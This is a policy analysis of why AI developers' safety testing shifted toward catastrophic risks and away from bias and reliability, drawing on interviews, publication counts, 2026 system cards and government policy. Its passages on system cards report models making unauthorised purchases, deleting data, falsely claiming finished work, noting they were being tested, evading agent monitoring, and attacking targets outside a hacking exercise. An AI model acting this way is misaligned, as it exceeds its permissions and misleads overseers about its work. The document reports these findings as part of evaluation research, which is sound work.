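In September and October 2025 the same team interviewed ten people who build or evaluate models. Five worked for companies, two for nonprofits, two at universities and one for a civil society group. The team found them through its own contacts and those people's contacts, so the interviews can suggest motives but not how common those motives are.

An employee who works on model design at an American company said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The employee said the company gave bias reasonable consideration but did not prioritize it, and downplayed it because of the political climate. An employee of a Canadian company called the environment a "touchy subject" and said companies don't report on it because they want to avoid looking bad.

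Reputation also explains the exception, sensitive content, which scored best on average among both developers and outsiders. A university researcher said that companies worry about toxic output because it fits the way they already manage risk to their reputation, and that they see less of that risk in bias or unequal performance. One screenshot of an insulting chatbot can embarrass its maker, but a hiring tool's tendency to rank one group slightly lower shows up only when many cases are compared.

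Some interviewees gave less self-interested reasons. An evaluator at a French company said there were few meaningful tests for most social impacts and that new ones took a long time to design. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that nobody can prescribe what counts as a fair outcome for a general-purpose model, because fairness depends on context and the model serves many contexts. It proposes specifying the processes that developers, and the companies that build on their models, should follow. This difficulty could explain why bias scores are low, but not why they fell, since fairness was no easier to define in 2022.

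None of the interviewees whom Reuel and colleagues quote blamed the decline in scores on catastrophic-capability testing or the people who fund it. This is only moderate evidence that neither was a cause, because the interview guide's examples of barriers were time, legal risk, reputation and resources, and it had no question about whether other safety tests had taken priority. The interviewers also showed people charts of the decline before asking them to explain it, which may have encouraged them to account for a trend they would not have noticed themselves. But the opening question was open-ended, and anyone who thought that work on bioweapons had crowded out work on bias could have said so.

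Earlier interviews also pointed to companies' interests. Between January and April 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 16 experts from AI developers, evaluation companies, universities and civil society groups. *Under the radar?* (2024), the resulting report, concluded that tests appeared to serve "corporate needs or academic curiosity rather than public or regulatory interests". Testing was voluntary, and policy proposals at the time let companies choose which evaluations to run, so a company could pick the ones that suited it. Evaluators without an existing relationship with a company struggled to get access to its models. Some interviewees said even a bad result might not change a decision to release a model.

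The Ada Lovelace Institute blamed corporate and academic motives, not philanthropic ones. But its interviews took place before Cybench and most of the other benchmarks from Open Philanthropy's 2023 call came out, so they provide little evidence about the effect of those grants.

### The companies' research papers

Companies also publish research papers, which can be compared with those from universities. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. A language model picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight topics. When a paper had authors from several institutions, each institution got a share of the credit.

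Strauss and colleagues found that corporate safety research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while attention to problems that appear once people use the models, including bias, declined. They write that research on ethics and bias "now only receives attention from academic researchers", but in discussing their data they make the milder claim that such work is far more prominent in universities' research than in companies'. They also left system cards out of the sample, so a company that tests every model for bias but reports the results only in system cards would seem to do no research on bias.

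Their most striking numbers come from a separate keyword search for papers on high-stakes uses and risks: medicine, finance, commerce, misinformation, persuasion and similar behaviour, disclosure, copyright, and accuracy. Only 67 of 1,527 corporate papers matched, or 4 percent, against 217 of 3,578 academic papers, or 6 percent. (These totals are lower than 9,439 because of the shared credit.)

The percentages are shares of all papers on generative AI, most of which have nothing to do with safety, and the search terms were rough. For medicine, Strauss and colleagues searched for "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so a paper on diagnosing disease would match only if it used one of those words. The search also caught papers that do not study risk. The language model classed only 18 percent of the finance papers and 26 percent of the medical ones as safety research.

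The gap between 4 and 6 percent is also modest, given that universities have no products to protect, and it varies by subject. Universities published about six times as many papers on misinformation and medicine as companies did, but only a little over twice as many papers in total. Companies published 24 papers on accuracy, which covers factual errors, invented facts and faulty code, and universities published 28. Accuracy papers therefore made up 1.6 percent of the corporate total and 0.8 percent of the academic total, as one would expect if companies study the faults that annoy customers.

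Google DeepMind wrote 969 of the 1,527 corporate papers, or 63 percent, while Anthropic wrote 62 papers and OpenAI wrote 64. The corporate average therefore mostly reflects Google DeepMind's research and reveals little about Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies whose research critics most often link to fears of catastrophe.

In the abstract of the version of their paper that the Social Science Research Council published in April 2025, Strauss and colleagues write that attention to bias waned "as commercial imperatives and existential risk concerns have taken precedence". The preprint's abstract omits that clause, but in the body they still write that commercial incentives and "x-risk" ideology, meaning a focus on existential risk, shape research priorities.

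Strauss and colleagues offer commercial and ideological explanations. On the commercial side, they note that Google DeepMind, which now builds the Gemini products, seems to publish less for competitive reasons, and that lawsuits over copyright and harmful chatbots give companies a reason not to publish evidence of harm. On the ideological side, they trace alignment and evaluation research to thinkers who worried about human extinction, and say that this outlook spread through research centres at Berkeley and Stanford. These explanations are plausible but untested, because the data cover only the papers' topics, not why people wrote them.

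The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation funded the paper. They support its authors' AI Disclosures Project, whose stated subject is the harm done by AI's "unrestrained commercialization". Omidyar was also one of the foundations behind the 2023 pledge on AI in the public interest. These ties are a reason to look harder at the paper's causal claims, though they do not make its counts wrong. The McGovern Foundation also gave to the AI Safety Fund, so it has supported both sides of the dispute.

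### System cards in 2026

Both studies end in 2025, and system cards have since become much longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, has more than 200 pages. The table divides the 192 pages of test results by subject, using the card's table of contents.

| Subject | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, autonomy and related catastrophic risks | 31 | 16% |
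| Cyberattack and safeguards against it | 14 | 7% |
| Harmful requests, child safety and mental health | 11 | 6% |
| Bias, political even-handedness and elections | 7 | 4% |
| Misuse and hijacking of agents | 13 | 7% |
| Alignment, apart from honesty | 44 | 23% |
| Honesty and made-up facts | 5 | 3% |
| Welfare of the model | 27 | 14% |
| General capabilities | 40 | 21% |

On a narrow count that excludes alignment, Anthropic gave 45 pages to catastrophic capabilities, 18 to harmful content and bias, and 5 to reliability. The ratio of catastrophic-capability pages to harmful-content and bias pages is 2.5 to 1, and it would be 5 to 1 if the alignment pages were counted with catastrophic capabilities. Page counts are a crude measure, since one chart can take as much room as ten results. The chapter on model welfare, about whether the model might have interests that matter morally, is longer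 than everything on harmful content and bias.

About three of the seven pages on bias cover BBQ, the stereotype test from 2021. The rest cover elections and even-handedness on political questions. Fox News reported that OpenAI had also built an automated system to measure political bias, and that GPT-5 showed significantly less of it than earlier models. Political bias is a legitimate subject, but testing for it doesn't measure whether a model treats women or ethnic minorities worse, and it matters more to a company that wants to avoid a quarrel with politicians.

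OpenAI organises its cards differently. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, opens with the seven most important safety facts about the release. The first is that the model is OpenAI's first to reach the Critical level of hacking ability in its safety framework. The others cover resistance to manipulation, alignment, the monitoring of agents, how easily the model could evade that monitoring, behaviour in workplaces, and sensitive conversations. Neither bias nor factual accuracy is on the list. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published two months earlier, similarly opened with ratings for hacking, biological and chemical risk, and AI's ability to improve itself.

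The Astra card still covers everyday harms. OpenAI tested responses to self-harm, violence and sexual content, ran separate tests for users under 18, and reported four versions of a health benchmark. The section on hallucinations contains one evaluation, which uses conversations that ChatGPT users had flagged for factual errors. It checks whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the reported one. Because these conversations come from ordinary use, the test is more relevant to reliability than a set of exam questions. However, they are deliberately difficult, so the results don't show how often the model is wrong in general.

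The chapter on alignment covers much of what a business would call reliability. In one set of simulated workplaces, OpenAI counted how often a model did something unintended, such as making an unauthorised purchase or deleting data. Before OpenAI added a policy telling the models when to ask for confirmation, Astra did so in 3.4 percent of tasks and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in 18.8 percent. Another test counted false claims to have finished coding work. Anthropic's alignment assessment also reports on false claims of completed tasks. Researchers who want to know whether an agent might one day deceive its overseers need this kind of measurement, as do managers who want to know whether the work got done.

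The alignment pages are therefore hard to classify. Reliability testing has almost disappeared from the cards if all of these pages count as preparation for catastrophe, but it has grown considerably since the exam-style benchmarks of 2023 if the tests of false reports and careless actions count as reliability. Reclassifying these tests would not add to the amount of bias testing, because neither an agent's honesty nor its caution shows how well it serves different groups.

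These cards come from only two companies, and both test extensively for catastrophic risks. The 2025 scores suggest that many developers publish far less on every subject. Reuel and colleagues gave xAI, which makes Grok, a 0 on all seven subjects for all three of its models in the sample.

### Company interests against outside grants

Outside funders do not pay for most of the tests in a system card. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations itself, and companies have far more money than the foundations that fund evaluation research. A grant can affect a developer's report only indirectly, by paying for a benchmark the developer adopts, supporting an outside evaluator the developer invites in, or spreading ideas its staff come to share.

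The fall in environmental reporting is a useful test of whether such influence caused the decline in social-impact reporting. A company that knows how much electricity it used can publish the figure with little work, so even a team busy with bioweapons tests could keep doing so. The score also fell most between 2022 and 2023, before Open Philanthropy opened its call for agent benchmarks. Commercial motives explain the fall better. Energy use had become embarrassing, as the Canadian interviewee said, and details of a model's hardware and computing power may help competitors.

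Comparing companies points the same way. The developers most involved in catastrophic-risk work report more on bias than the others do, the opposite of what we would expect if concern about catastrophe had pushed bias out of release reports. In Reuel and colleagues' scores, the founders of the Frontier Model Forum (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) average 1.49 on bias across 49 models, while the other companies average 0.42 across 106 models. The founders are richer and more closely watched than most of the others, which probably explains much of their lead. Still, the comparison suggests that a developer can do both kinds of testing, and that most of the missing reporting on bias comes from companies with little involvement in catastrophic risk.

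This comparison doesn't rule out that catastrophic-capability testing displaced other tests within a company over time. Anthropic and Google both scored lower on bias in later reports, while their catastrophic-capability testing expanded. A team with a fixed amount of time before a launch may well cut one test to make room for another. The scores and published interviews aren't enough to tell whether that happened.

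The commercial explanation also has a weakness. If profit were the whole explanation, universities and nonprofits that built models would be expected to test more for bias than they did, because they had no product to protect. They scored lower on bias than companies, at 0.38 for academic developers and 0.50 for nonprofits, against 0.76 for companies. The samples are small, with 8 academic models and 12 from nonprofits, and a lack of staff and money may explain the low scores. Academic developers did much better than companies on unequal performance and environmental cost.

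Commercial interests also don't easily explain the chapters on catastrophic risk. A company that wanted only to sell its model would have little reason to announce, as Anthropic does, that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Publishing such findings can still help the business by reassuring governments and corporate customers and by advertising how capable the model is. Public commitments and new laws, which led companies to adopt and publish their safety frameworks, probably matter more. The 27 pages on model welfare are even harder to explain by sales or regulation, which suggests that the beliefs of a company's staff also affect what it tests.

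If so, critics are partly right that worry about advanced AI affects developers' priorities. But founders' and employees' convictions are different from foundation grants, and Anthropic and OpenAI could have run bias tests even if a call for proposals had excluded every fairness project. Strauss and colleagues blame an ideology within the companies, and do not claim that philanthropic money bought the companies' research agenda.

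Outside money is easiest to find in the sections on external testing. Grants and public budgets gave the developers independent evaluators for autonomy, deception and hacking. METR, an Audacious Project grantee, tested whether Anthropic's model could speed up AI research, and its findings agreed with the company's. Apollo Research, which Open Philanthropy helped to start, spent three days testing Astra for deception and sabotage. It warned that a low rate of misbehaviour was weak evidence, partly because the model's reasoning often included statements that it was being tested. The publicly funded UK institute tested Astra in simulated hacking exercises and found that it sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise.

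## How laws and government policy changed what was tested

Between 2023 and 2025, governments gave AI companies strong reasons to test for weapons, cyberattack and loss-of-control risks, and much weaker reasons to test for bias. Government policy, rather than philanthropic funding, could therefore explain the growth in catastrophic-capability testing. Private funders may also have influenced that policy, because some government advisers came from organisations funded by existential-risk philanthropies. However, governments made their sharpest moves away from bias in 2025, after most of the change in published benchmarks had happened.

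### Britain's taskforce and the Bletchley summit

Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce began work in June 2023 under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, and became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) named seven advisers. Three were national security officials, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Two were AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. The other two were a family doctor and the prime minister's representative for an upcoming AI safety summit.

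The taskforce also announced its first partners, including Redwood Research, RAND, the Center for AI Safety and the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits. Another partner, ARC Evals (later METR), had already tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for the ability to copy themselves and adapt without human help. Only the Collective Intelligence Project joined to work on social evaluations, lending its two co-founders. By the end of October, Hogarth (2023) counted 11 partners and described their fields as biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour.

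The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a public introduction to the November summit at Bletchley Park, defined AI safety as preventing harm of any kind from AI, whether to one person or the whole world. But the government limited the summit to two risks, misuse and loss of control. In Harding and Kirk-Giannini's terms, it used the Safety Conception to define AI safety and the Catastrophic Conception to set the summit's agenda.

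Officials argued that existing international bodies, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, and national policies were best placed to deal with bias, misinformation and job losses. This argument does not depend on ranking catastrophe above discrimination. But the international bodies mainly write principles, treaties and codes of conduct. None was building a testing programme like Britain's, so bias was left without one.

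The AI Safety Institute, which replaced the taskforce that month, had a wider mandate than the summit. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four likely areas for early evaluations:

- abilities that could help malicious users, in fields such as hacking, biology and disinformation
- societal impacts, including biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy harms and effects on democracy
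- the strength of a system's safeguards
- loss of control, including the ability to deceive people or replicate.

In the same month that Open Philanthropy excluded discrimination tests from its call for agent benchmarks, the British government's written plans included them. The AI Safety Institute later hired Chris Summerfield, a neuroscientist at Oxford, to lead its societal work, according to one of its progress reports.

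### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in early 2025. The companies included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with others from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates. Each framework would explain how the company measures the risks of its most advanced models and which severe risks it would consider intolerable. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits.

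Anthropic had already published its safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind released one a few days before the Seoul summit. The commitments made there spread the practice to companies that might not otherwise have adopted it. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists later frameworks from Naver, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and others, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12 companies published or updated one in 2025.

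The Seoul commitments were narrower than an earlier promise. In July 2023, seven American companies had told the White House that they would test their models for societal risks such as bias and discrimination, as well as for biological and cyber risks. In the Seoul text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies promised frameworks focused on severe risks. A company could keep that promise without testing for fairness. Companies could have classed large-scale discrimination as severe, but the leading frameworks concentrate on weapons, hacking and AI research. Among those who welcomed the agreement, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, was unusual in listing bias as one of the most pressing concerns.

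### Public programmes on societal effects

Governments funded some research on other risks, and two of the main programmes also date from May 2024. At the Seoul summit, Britain announced £8.5 million (about $10.6 million) for research on "systemic AI safety", which concerns the people, services and institutions that AI affects. That was roughly the size of Schmidt Sciences' 2025 awards. The first round offered up to £200,000 each to about 20 projects on subjects such as deepfakes, misinformation and the failure of AI systems in healthcare or finance. The programme could fund social-impact and reliability research, although fairness was not its main focus.

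That same month, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Testers first check what a model can do, then try to make it misbehave, and finally watch ordinary people use it. NIST wanted to learn whether a system would be reliable, private and fair once people relied on it, which cannot be determined from benchmark scores alone.

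The ARIA pilot used harmless tasks to stand in for sensitive ones. In one, a chatbot had to discuss television programmes without revealing the plot, which tested whether it could withhold protected information. This design suits social-impact and reliability evaluation better than most of the benchmarks in the published reviews. But field tests with human participants are slow and expensive, and ARIA was still a pilot when American policy changed.

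### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from a year later. A company can show that it complies by following a voluntary code, whose safety chapter sets out which risks to assess and how.

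The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires developers to always assess four "specified" risks. They must also list other possible risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, and then decide which of them count as systemic.

| Risk | Place in the Code | Must the developer assess it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks | Specified risk | Always |
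| Loss of control | Specified risk | Always |
| Large-scale cyberattack | Specified risk | Always |
| Harmful manipulation of large groups or decision-makers | Specified risk | Always |
| Discrimination | Example of a risk to consider; "discriminatory bias" is also a possible source of other risks | Only if the developer finds it systemic |
| Harm to privacy or the environment | Examples of risks to consider | Only if the developer finds them systemic |
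| Unreliable performance | Possible source of other risks | Not as a risk in its own right |

To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, have a significant effect on the EU market, and be able to spread widely. Discrimination easily meets the last two conditions, since one model may screen job applications for thousands of employers. The first is harder to meet, because a weak model can rank applicants unfairly as readily as a strong one. Weak models can also produce propaganda, yet the drafters kept manipulation on the compulsory list.

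For every systemic risk, the Code requires a developer to run up-to-date evaluations and, in most cases, bring in independent outside evaluators. It suggests at least 20 business days for the work. For the four specified risks, the developer must also set measurable levels of danger based on what a model can do, including at least one level that the model has not reached. Checking whether a model has crossed such a level requires testing its capabilities, so the Code creates a lasting demand for catastrophic-capability testing. By contrast, a company that decides its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination need not test for discrimination under this chapter. Prandi and colleagues sorted benchmark questions using categories from the Code's list of risk sources, which is much broader than the compulsory risks.

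Discrimination was on the compulsory list in an earlier draft, but the drafters took it off in the third, in March 2025, as Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* reported. Politicians who had negotiated the Act objected in a *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the EU commissioner responsible, that assessing risks to rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary". They said they had never intended this. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, argued in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the draft made Europe an outlier. The group pointed out that the Act refers to international work that recognises harmful bias as a risk of these models, and that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* had covered privacy and environmental harm.

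The independent experts who chaired the drafting defended their general approach on legal grounds in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They said that the Act's definition centres on risk specific to capabilities at or beyond the current frontier. They had assumed that these rules would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. Each side can find support in the definition, which covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of models but includes harm to fundamental rights among the effects that count. The Act's separate rules on high-risk systems address bias in hiring and lending, but none applied before 2026.

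Europe no longer looks like an outlier. Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 edition of the safety report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They note in a footnote that the 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. They explained that the evidence on frontier risks is especially uncertain, which makes a careful review more useful there, and that a new United Nations panel would cover broader concerns. The report still has a chapter on reliability.

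### The 2025 turn in Britain and the United States

In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new criminal misuse team and said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change, and Hogarth, by then its chair, said it had focused on security from the start.

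That account fits the taskforce's advisers and partners in 2023 better than it fits the institute's founding mandate, which named biased outputs and systemic discrimination as subjects for evaluation. In The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute warned that the government might not address a range of harms it had promised to tackle through its own institute.

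Kyle (2025) told the chair of the House of Commons science committee in a letter that AI capabilities relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months, and that the new focus would match what the public expected of such a body. He argued that the department had not abandoned bias, because it dealt with it through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways to reduce discrimination. But the Challenge offered at most £400,000 when it opened in 2023, less than 1 percent of the institute's annual spending.

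The United States changed course more abruptly. In January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required companies to give the government the results of safety tests on their most powerful models. The order had also told agencies to guard against discrimination by AI, so revoking it weakened both sides of the testing dispute.

In March, Wired reported that NIST had sent new terms to outside researchers working with the American AI Safety Institute. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them and asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". In June, the Commerce Department turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its evaluations were to concentrate on demonstrable national security risks, such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. In July,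 the administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its main guidance on AI risk.

In April the National Science Foundation said it would end grants that no longer fitted its priorities, including those on diversity, equity and inclusion and on misinformation. The Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting office, put the first round at 402 grants worth $233 million, and the total passed 1,000 grants within weeks. Many of the grants concerned science education. These totals do not separate out AI research, so the loss to fairness evaluation cannot be calculated from them. If a tenth of the first round's money had been for fairness evaluation, the loss would have exceeded the $20 million that the Foundation and Amazon had planned to spend on their joint fairness programme.

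It is hard to blame existential-risk philanthropy for these cuts. The Trump administration objected to fairness research on political grounds, but it also distrusted people who warned of an AI catastrophe. Days before Britain renamed its institute, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Government preferences seemed to affect what companies tested. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only ideologically neutral language models, and by November both OpenAI and Anthropic had published evaluations of political bias.

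### Which came first

Dangerous-capability tests began before government involvement, and the first government programmes began at almost the same time as the large grants.

| Date | Government action | Testing and funding at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Before June 2023 | None specific to these tests | ARC Evals tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic |
| June to September 2023 | UK taskforce recruits staff and partners | Anthropic publishes its safety framework |
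| November 2023 | Bletchley summit; UK institute opens | Open Philanthropy opens its agent-benchmark call |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Google DeepMind publishes its framework; WMDP is already out and Cybench follows in August |
| February 2025 | UK institute drops bias from its focus | Open Philanthropy opens its second call |
| March to July 2025 | EU moves discrimination off the compulsory list; US renames its institute and cuts grants | Bias tests have been about 14 percent of new safety datasets since 2023 |

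The share of bias tests in Röttger and colleagues' catalogue fell almost entirely between 2021 and 2023, so the 2025 decisions came too late to explain it. Most of the fall also came before the taskforce and the summit. The timing of the later drop in developers' reporting is harder to compare with policy changes. Scores for reporting on bias fell steeply in the third quarter of 2024, just after the Seoul summit, so companies may have begun to shift their effort towards the risks they had promised to measure. But Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed at Seoul, and on average they reported more on bias than other companies.

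The government programmes of 2023 and Open Philanthropy's call came within a few months of each other, so their effects cannot be separated by timing. They probably affected different things. The call funded academic groups to build benchmarks, while the institutes and commitments gave companies a reason to let outsiders test their models and to publish the results. The Code came after the growth in testing and makes it harder to reverse.

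### Whether private funders shaped the policies

Critics who suspect that philanthropies and companies set the governments' agenda can point to people, proposals and vocabulary. Christiano, the British taskforce's adviser, had founded the organisation that housed ARC Evals and was married to the Open Philanthropy grantmaker who led the agent-benchmark call. In April 2024 the Commerce Department made him head of AI safety at the American institute. The taskforce said its staff included researchers who had worked at Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. All three had received Open Philanthropy grants, including about $25 million for Redwood between 2021 and 2023.

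Some of the same people worked on more than one government process. When Hogarth arrived, the British department had a single researcher on frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who later became a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the EU Code's safety chapter. Bengio, who advised the taskforce and chaired the international safety report, also chaired that drafting group. But the drafters did not all have the same priorities. Anka Reuel, a vice-chair of another group, was lead author of the study that documented how little developers report on social impacts.

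The best-known proposal came from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity while on leave. In the summer of 2023, his *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?* ranked possible tasks from P0, without which nothing else would be useful, to P3, which would be nice to have.

| Clark's proposal | Rank | What Britain did |
|---|---|---|
| Get access to the leading models | P0 | Three companies promised access in June 2023 |
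| Test for misuse and misalignment | P1 | Both fell within the institute's four areas |
| Test for societal impact, including bias | P2 | One of the four areas until 2025 |
| Publish expert reviews of the field | P2 | Commissioned the international safety report |
| Give grants | P3 | Announced £8.5 million in 2024 |

The match is close, but it is weak evidence that Clark's essay caused these decisions. The essay mentions Hogarth's appointment, and the prime minister had announced the promise of access, Clark's first priority, before that appointment. Clark also suggested that the taskforce combine existing bias tests, such as BBQ, into one suite and find out which of them worked. Clark ranked this task lower because universities, companies and research groups such as Data & Society were already doing it, while a government could check claims about weapons against classified information.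 Officials made similar arguments in the introduction to the summit and in the institute's founding document, perhaps because they had listened to people like Clark or because the argument is a natural one for a government to make.

Governments also adopted companies' vocabulary. When the Frontier Model Forum launched in July 2023, its founders defined frontier models as those that exceed the most advanced existing ones. Two months later, the British taskforce added "Frontier" to its name. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute complained that the founders' definition excluded existing models from regulation and attention, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported. The British government changed the definition to cover models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, so current models counted. The AI Act also uses the phrase "match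 or exceed".

The frameworks are the clearest case of a private idea becoming public policy. ARC Evals promoted them in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one after discussions with ARC Evals staff. Within eight months, governments had persuaded 16 companies to promise to adopt frameworks too. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, publicly welcomed the agreement. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, the Open Philanthropy grantmaker describes the frameworks as arguably a success for the existential-risk community.

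Officials gave a different reason for their interest in testing. The taskforce said that without a neutral third party, AI companies would be "marking their own homework". Clark also warned that companies would lobby the taskforce and try to capture it, and wanted governments to have enough technical skill to resist. A government that tests models itself depends less on what companies claim, but companies may still have influenced what it tests.

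National security officials had their own reasons to care about biological weapons and hacking, and both subjects stayed on the British and American agendas in 2025 after ministers had turned against other parts of AI safety. The influence of private funders is easier to see in tests for loss of control, which grew out of a research community that the philanthropies had supported for years. Few defence ministries were asking for these tests in 2023. The Bletchley agenda and the EU Code both include loss of control, and Kyle still warned in his letter of risks from "the models themselves". The American centre left loss of control out of its list of demonstrable risks.

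## Whether the money drew resources away from fairness and reliability work

No one has shown that grants for catastrophic-capability testing took money or researchers away from fairness work, and most of the evidence suggests they did not. That evidence is weak, however, because most studies measured public opinion or collaboration rather than budgets or careers. The clearest displacement happened within AI safety, where Open Philanthropy funded more evaluation and less other technical research.

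Evaluation funding could displace fairness and reliability work in four ways. A funder could close a fairness programme to pay for hacking tests. Researchers could switch topics to win a grant. Students who would have studied bias could follow fellowships and prizes into AI safety. Journals and policymakers could shift their limited attention to catastrophic risks, even if budgets and careers stayed the same.

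### Funders

A funder can take money from fairness work only if it was paying for some or would have started to. Open Philanthropy doesn't appear to have had a programme of fairness benchmarks that it could have cut. Its review of 2024 also covers housing reform in New York and research that could lead to treatments for snakebite and malaria. The Audacious Project's backers, who paid for METR's largest grant, give mostly to health and poverty. If these donors had spent less on testing AI, the money seems more likely to have gone to a malaria programme than to a bias benchmark.

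A few funders paid for both kinds of work. The Packard Foundation supported tests for dangerous capabilities but evidently did not abandon social questions as a result, since it joined Humanity AI in 2025.

Among funders, the US National Science Foundation came closest to switching from fairness to safety, first running a fairness programme with Amazon and later a safety programme with Open Philanthropy. But the agreement with Amazon covered three years from 2019, so it was due to end anyway. Nothing published shows that officials considered renewing the fairness programme and chose the safety programme instead, which would count as displacement.

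Foundations that specialise in AI's social effects could also have lost interest once the risk of extinction from AI was in the news. The Ford and MacArthur foundations are two of the main supporters of work on these effects. The table lists their grants to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI; AI for the People; and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded.

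| Recipient | Grants made in 2021 | Grants made in 2023, to November |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | $0.57 million | $1.83 million |
| AI for the People | $0.50 million | $0.35 million |
| DAIR | $2.00 million | $1.10 million |
| Total | $3.07 million | $3.28 million |

The total rose slightly, but only because the Algorithmic Justice League received more. The other two received less than in 2021. The comparison is rough because most of the grants run for two to five years, and Ford's 2021 grant to DAIR was still paying out in 2023. Foundations also plan grants months ahead, so the 2023 figures may be too early to show a reaction to that year's debate. The $500 million that Humanity AI pledged in 2025 is better evidence that these donors did not pull back.

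Reliability work probably gained from the new money, through Schmidt Sciences' awards and Open Philanthropy's grants for benchmarks of ordinary professional work.

### Researchers

A grant for hacking tests can draw people away from fairness only if the same people could do either. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how much safety and ethics researchers overlap. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords, then a language model, to pick out 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics. They scored each paper from 0 (pure ethics) to 1 (pure safety), based on the share of its matching keywords that came from the safety list, and scored each author the same way using all of that person's papers.

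Roytburg and Miller then linked any two authors who had written a paper together. About 83 percent of the links joined people from the same group, compared with about 51 percent expected if authors had chosen partners without regard to group. Chains of five or fewer links connected 16.9 percent of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 percent when group labels were assigned at random.

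If the two communities are largely separate, that would limit displacement, since most of the people who won hacking grants would not have been testing for bias anyway. But Roytburg and Miller's method exaggerates the separation, because it labels authors using the same papers that link them. Two people who have published only with each other always get the same score, so their link always counts as one within a group. Roytburg and Miller checked their results by shuffling the labels among authors, but this does not remove the effect.

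The 83 percent figure also provides little evidence about people who work on both safety and ethics. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 2,328 (51 percent) had written both kinds. The published percentages are exactly consistent with every link joining two people labelled safety or ethics, which suggests that the analysis either left out the mixed authors or assigned them to a side. Some of them may be mixed only because a safety paper used a word from the ethics list. Others could easily move to whichever work is funded, like Percy Liang's group at Stanford, which built a benchmark covering bias before it won a grant for one on hacking.

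Roytburg and Miller did not track whether the mixed authors moved towards safety over time, which a test of displacement would require. They counted 510 safety and ethics papers in 2020 and 1,871 in 2024, but the two fields together made up only about 6 percent of papers at these conferences over the whole period. A growing safety field could therefore have recruited mainly from researchers working on other topics.

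Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to convert the title and abstract of each safety and ethics paper into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists. The two groups of papers have become more alike over time, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to the average ethics paper. If money were pulling ethics researchers into safety topics, one would expect ethics papers to have moved more toward safety papers. The trend could also come from AI writing tools, which make papers sound alike, or from the decision to collect part of the safety sample from the websites of chosen laboratories.

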